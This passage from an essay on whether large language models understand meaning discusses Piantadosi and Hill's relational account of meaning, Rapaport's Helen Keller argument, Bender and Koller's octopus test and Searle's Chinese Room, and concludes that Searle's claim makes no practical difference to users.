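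### Meaning from other words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022) that reference is only part of meaning, and perhaps not the central part. The word "unicorn" refers to nothing, yet people know what it means. On their account, a concept gets much of its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. Knowing what a stamp is, for example, requires knowing how it relates to letters, postage and delivery, which someone could learn without ever touching a stamp. If a model's internal states are related to each other in similar ways, the model has captured part of the meaning. Finding out whether they are requires examining those states, because knowing that the model learned by predicting text isn't enough to settle the question.

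This proposal connects two of the senses of understanding. A network of concepts in the right relations is a kind of internal model, and a system that uses it should be able to handle new cases. The proposal also gives researchers something to look for inside the network, which Searle's argument doesn't. The proposal's weakness is that a set of relations may fit more than one subject. A dictionary in an unknown language relates thousands of words to each other, but a reader who knows no other language might study it for years without learning which word means "rope".

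William Rapaport has defended a similar view for much longer. In an essay on Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer, he quotes a colleague who said a computer could come to understand language "The same way Helen Keller did." Keller's teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Rapaport thinks the feeling of the water and the feeling of the letters both had to become states of her mind before she could connect them. Linking the word to the thing then meant linking two internal items, and he sees no reason a computer couldn't do this by handling symbols. Searle's man is in a different position because he receives only one kind of item that he can't interpret.

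Rapaport thinks a system needs internal representatives of external objects to understand language, and that a language model trained only on text lacks them. He would expect cameras and other sensors to help, whereas Searle thought they would only supply more symbols. Keller's case supports Rapaport less than it seems to, because she could touch things and had a teacher who responded to her. Her case shows how little contact with the world a person may need to understand language, but not that anyone could understand it without any.

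Another dispute is whether a model trained on text has already had some contact with the world. The people who wrote the text had seen ropes and bears, and what they wrote depends on how ropes and bears behave. A reader who has never been to Scotland can learn from books that the Forth Bridge is red, crosses an estuary near Edinburgh and carries trains. Most people who talk about the bridge know it this way, and nobody doubts that they are referring to it. Collins learned to talk about gravitational-wave detectors in much the same way.

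Sceptics answer that these people already had a language tied to things they had seen, and added the bridge to it, while a model begins with nothing. Some philosophers therefore argue that a model's sentence about the Forth Bridge can refer to the bridge even if the model has no thoughts about anything, because the sentence belongs to a language that people already use to talk about bridges. This would explain why people can learn facts from a model's text, but it leaves open whether the model understands what it wrote.

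### What later models can settle

Bender and Koller tried their bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives usable advice on bears and sticks. This alone proves little, because the internet contains plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus had read only two people's messages. The mathematical results of 2026 are a better test because they required correct use of concepts in arguments that nobody had written down. Anyone who took the octopus to show that such systems would always fail at something new was wrong.

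The stricter claim, that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, is harder to test. Many current models also learn from images, from people's ratings and from running programs or checking proofs. Bender and Koller accepted that training with more than text might be enough to teach meaning, so a success by such a model doesn't refute them. A fair test would take a model trained only on text and ask it questions about ordinary objects that its training text doesn't answer. If it did well, defenders of the strict claim could still say it had learned to give the right answers without learning what the words mean. But then the claim would no longer predict anything about what models can do.

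Searle assumed perfect answers from the start, so better answers can't count against his argument. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that the argument is out of date because language models can map words onto meaning, whereas the programs Searle discussed arguably could not. A language model does represent far more about a word than Schank's programs did. But its representations are lists of numbers, and a patient man with a rule book could do the arithmetic by hand without learning what any of it was about. Anyone who accepted Searle's reasoning in 1980 therefore has no new reason to give it up. Those who think meaning depends on a concept's role can now point to a system in which the roles are far richer, but they still have to reject Searle's third or fourth premise before this can count as understanding.

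A convincing imitation is also weak evidence of conscious experience. A model can describe the taste of a burned hamburger as well as any customer, but it learned the description from people who had tasted one, so the description is little evidence of whether the model tastes anything.

No test could refute Searle's claim, but it also makes no difference to what a user can expect. If he is right, a machine with no understanding in his sense could explain a contract correctly, notice that a clause had changed and work out the consequences. A lawyer deciding whether to rely on the machine has to find out whether it does these things, and the result will be the same whether or not it understands in Searle's sense.
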